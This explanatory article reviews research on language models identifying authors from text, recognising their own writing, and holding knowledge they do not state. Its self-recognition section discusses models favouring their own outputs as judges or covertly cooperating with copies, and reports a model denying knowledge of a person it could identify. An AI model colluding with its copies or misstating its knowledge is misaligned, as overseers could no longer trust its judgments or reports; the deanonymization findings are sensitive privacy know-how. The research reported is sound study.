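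A small trial with 19 real people suggests that caricature played some part. Averaged over the traits, the probes were about 55% accurate early in a conversation and 80% accurate later. The participants could see the probes' readings as they typed, which may have changed how they wrote.

To predict psychological traits, researchers must also choose which hidden state to read. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) predicted people's valence, arousal, empathy and distress, both at a given moment and averaged for each person. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a document generally worked best. Some of the models they tested also keep a separate hidden state for the user. This state was rarely the best predictor, but adding it to the others improved the results, so it seems to hold information about the person that a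 single document does not.

### Matching texts by the same author

Many earlier authorship tests gave the model other texts for comparison. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) showed models pairs of articles from the *Guardian*, each about 1,060 words long, and asked whether the same person wrote both. Pairs by the same author covered different topics, and pairs by different authors covered the same topic, so a model that relied on topic would do worse than chance.

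In a test with 100 same-author and 100 different-author pairs of texts, GPT-4 Turbo identified 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it labeled as matches were correct. Its overall accuracy was about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Baichuan 2 identified 97% of the same-author pairs, but only because it labeled nearly every pair a match.

In a second test, the models searched a list of machine-learning abstracts by five authors for one by the same author as a target paper. Nine of the 49 other papers were by that author, so a random choice would be right 18% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, but only 53% when it was prompted to ignore the topic and focus on features such as punctuation and rare words. A simple search for the abstract closest in meaning scored 46%. With only ten target papers, these differences are imprecise, but they suggest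 that topic contributed a lot to the model's score. All the texts were also public, so the models could have seen them in training.

### Naming someone from a single text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. To rule out a leak from her account, she repeated the test through a developer interface and on a friend's computer. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle had similar success with 1,132 words of an unpublished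 novel.

Claude could not name Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. It sometimes named other members of their social circle instead, including Piper. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, finds Claude's correct identifications of Piper less impressive for this reason. Piper is the best-known writer in a particular style, so a model might name her for anything in that style and be right whenever she was the author.

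A much larger study can test this objection. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked for the author's name. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The largest collection contained 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, but one of the researchers had access because he had helped run the conference.

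Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. Guessing from a short list of default names could not produce the highest of these scores across thousands of reviewers. Fable 5.2's confidence ratings also helped show when to trust it. On the public texts described below, it was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or higher. Mills's objection still applies to any single success, so one writer's experience is weak evidence.

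The researchers repeated the test on 2,000 of the reviews, this time with a list of 3,672 reviewers' names in the prompt. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1% because some reviewers had chosen not to appear on the list. The model therefore identified the reviewer in about 90% of the cases where that person was listed.

| Test | Text provided | Possible answers | Chance | Best score |
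| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues, article pairs | Two articles, about 1,060 words each | Same author or not | 50% | About 67% |
| Wen and colleagues, papers | 50 abstracts | 49 papers | 18% | 70% |
| Desai and colleagues, ICML reviews | One review | Any name | Near 0% | 55.5% |
| Desai and colleagues, ICML reviews with a list | One review | 3,672 names | 0.03% | 76.1% |
| Desai and colleagues, Reddit | One comment | Any username | Near 0% | 31% |

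The tasks differ, so the scores in the table don't cleanly measure progress between 2024 and 2026. Wen and colleagues had models compare texts by people who might not appear in their training data. Desai and colleagues had models name the author from what they had learned in training, and longer texts provided more clues. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words.

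### What gives the author away

Memorization cannot explain the ICML result, because the reviews had never been public. The public texts that Desai and colleagues used were Reddit comments, stories, papers and journal reviews, all of which appeared after the release of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out later, but its training data ended in June 2026, before any of these texts existed.

Naming an unknown writer seems to require memory of that person's other writing. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. The researchers also gave models only a person's name or username and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0.

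The models might still recognise an author's subject and not their style. To test this, the researchers took 34 recent papers on language processing and asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given five keywords and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When asked who wrote the paper after reading the full text, it was right for 76%. The full text helps, but it also contains more detail about the research and references to the authors' own earlier work. Such references were a strong clue in the journal reviews, where Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others.

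To better understand the role of style, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style but keep the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to identify the author again.

| Text | Model naming the author | Original | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews contributed by six researchers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | About 41% | About 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
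| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Wording seems to have mattered most for the reviews, where accuracy fell by more than half. For papers and stories, paraphrasing left most of the information intact, which suggests that the models relied mainly on content. But a paraphrase can preserve some habits of style, such as the order in which a reviewer raises points, so the remaining accuracy may not come entirely from subject matter.

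These results weaken the anonymity of anyone who has published a lot of writing online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent with internet access re-identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. Paraphrasing protects writers only partly, and deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. People with little public writing are much harder to name, although a model can still guess their traits.

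### Recognising its own writing

A model that could reliably recognise its own text might favour it when judging other models, or cooperate with copies of itself unnoticed. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested a chat model for this ability and looked for a direction in its hidden states that represents it. They had the model summarise articles or continue passages, then showed it one of its own texts next to one by a person or another model.

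At first the model usually picked its own text, but its texts were often longer than the others, and it was using their length as a clue. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from a person's but largely lost the ability to tell it from that of other chat models.

Ackerman and Panickssery then showed the chat model one text at a time and compared the probabilities it gave to having written each one. It gave its own text a higher probability than the human text in 52% to 66% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and the 52% was not distinguishable from chance. The base model, which has no chat training, scored about 50% on every dataset. They conclude that the chat model had learned about its own writing during its later training. It may instead have learned how chat assistants write, which would explain why it struggled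 to tell its own writing from that of other assistants.

To find a direction, the researchers selected 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had answered correctly about both. They took the hidden states just before the model gave its answer and computed the mean difference from the human texts to the model's own. They then removed the parts of this difference that favoured particular answers, such as "Yes" or the letter "A".

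Adding the resulting vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model answer that it wrote every text, and subtracting it could make the model answer that it wrote none. Removing the direction at layer 16 reduced the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about half to under 30%, regardless of who had written them. Its answers to unrelated questions did not change, so the direction is not a general tendency to say yes. In another test, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only at the tokens of the text being judged, not at the answer position. This also changed which of two texts the model claimed.

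The direction clearly affects whether the model claims a text, but it is much less certain that it represents who actually wrote the text. In all 290 pairs, the model had claimed its own text and denied the human one, so the average difference mixes authorship with the model's decision to claim the text. Removing the direction from the text's tokens made the model less sure of the right answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where no effect would give about 50%. The texts that scored highest along the direction were cheerful and conversational, and the lowest were unpleasant or technical, so a human writer with a friendly, helpful tone might score as high as the model.

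Later studies reached conflicting conclusions about how well models can identify a text's writer. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models which of them had written a text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with those two families.

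St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. The 21 models they tested scored higher when comparing two texts than when judging one alone. The models also tended to pick the text they considered better as their own. A strong model could therefore appear to recognise its own writing when the other text came from a weak model, but would score below chance when it came from a stronger one.

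To correct for this, the team estimated how each model would do against another with the same rating on a public leaderboard. In the easiest format, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance, 17 of them by a statistically reliable margin. Some recognition therefore remains after adjusting for quality, but leaderboard ratings measure quality only roughly, and the team did not control for length.

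St. Amand and colleagues also found that a little training improved recognition, including in formats and subjects the training had not covered. After this training, two of the three models ranked their own answers higher when acting as judges. When they trained one of those two to claim another model's text as its own, it began to favour that model's answers instead.

Current models are very good at the broader task of identifying which company's model wrote a text. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It can apparently recognise a style shared by a company's models, which falls far short of distinguishing its own writing from that of a closely related model.

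Developers could also make a model's text easier to recognise. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) steered a model with a random vector as it wrote, then identified its text with over 98% accuracy from the hidden states of a model that read it. This shows that a mark the researchers added while one model wrote can be detected in the hidden states of another model reading the text.

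### Information that a model has but does not state

A model that refuses a question or answers it wrongly may still have the information. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used a developer interface. The model was the same, so most of the missing answers came from how it responded in Claude Code, not from a lack of information.

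More reasoning also raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on comments from 19 Reddit accounts that it had rated as a little familiar, from 8.4% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44.2% at the highest. The extra information must already have been in the model's weights, since it could not look anything up. But the reasoning may have retrieved that information after the model finished reading the comment, so it may not have been in the hidden states at that point.

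A model's hidden states can hold information about a writer that its answers don't reflect. In Ackerman and Panickssery's base model, the hidden states lay further along the self-recognition direction for model-written texts than for human ones, much as they did in the chat model. But the base model's answers about authorship were no better than chance, and a text's position along the direction correlated with the answer only in the chat model. Tam's probe on political tweets likewise separated the parties much better than the model's answers did.

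A model's statements about its own knowledge can also mislead. Stevens (2026) reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude said it did not know who he was but reliably identified him from his writing. The ICML result shows that familiarity ratings predict success well on average, so such contradictions may be uncommon.

*Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, recommends reducing the gap by making the model choose between candidates. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "I don't know", 0.3 to George Eliot and 0.1 to Virginia Woolf. Asked an open question, it will most likely answer "I don't know", which hides the fact that it rates Eliot three times as likely as Woolf. If it has to choose between the two novelists, the probability of Eliot becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

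Even this method reveals only what somebody thinks to ask about. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern therefore proposes a test that needs no questions. Researchers would use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that stay constant when an author changes subject, then hold those features fixed while the model reads a different author. The resulting drop in the model's ability to predict the text would measure how much its picture of the writer normally helps. Gwern reports no results, and holding features fixed could also harm prediction for unrelated reasons.

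Probes have the opposite weakness. A probe that separates two unknown bloggers shows that their texts produce different hidden states, but the probe gets the names from its training labels. The model may not link either style to a name. This could well be true of Piper's friends, whose writing seemed familiar enough for Claude to guess the right social circle.

A correct answer shows that the model has the information somewhere, but not where or in what form. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, citing her clipped sentences and subject matter. It might have used either, or something it did not mention. Piper found that the explanations for correct guesses were often nonsense. Desai and colleagues had a model check 5,414 factual claims in the explanations for ICML reviews, and it judged 96% supported. But a true claim about a reviewer can still be a justification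 that the model produced after choosing the name.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model uses some of the same knowledge to recognise a person and to imitate them. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. It then tried to name the user from each comment. Among users it rated as familiar, it recognised at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 whose real comments it could identify, but for only 9 of the 219 whose real comments it could not. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so others might not find them similar to the user's real comments. The imitations could also depend on the user's favourite subjects.

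To find where a model stores this knowledge, researchers would have to probe and patch its hidden states as it processes an unsigned text. Outside researchers can do this only with open models, and the one open model in Desai and colleagues' naming test performed worst.
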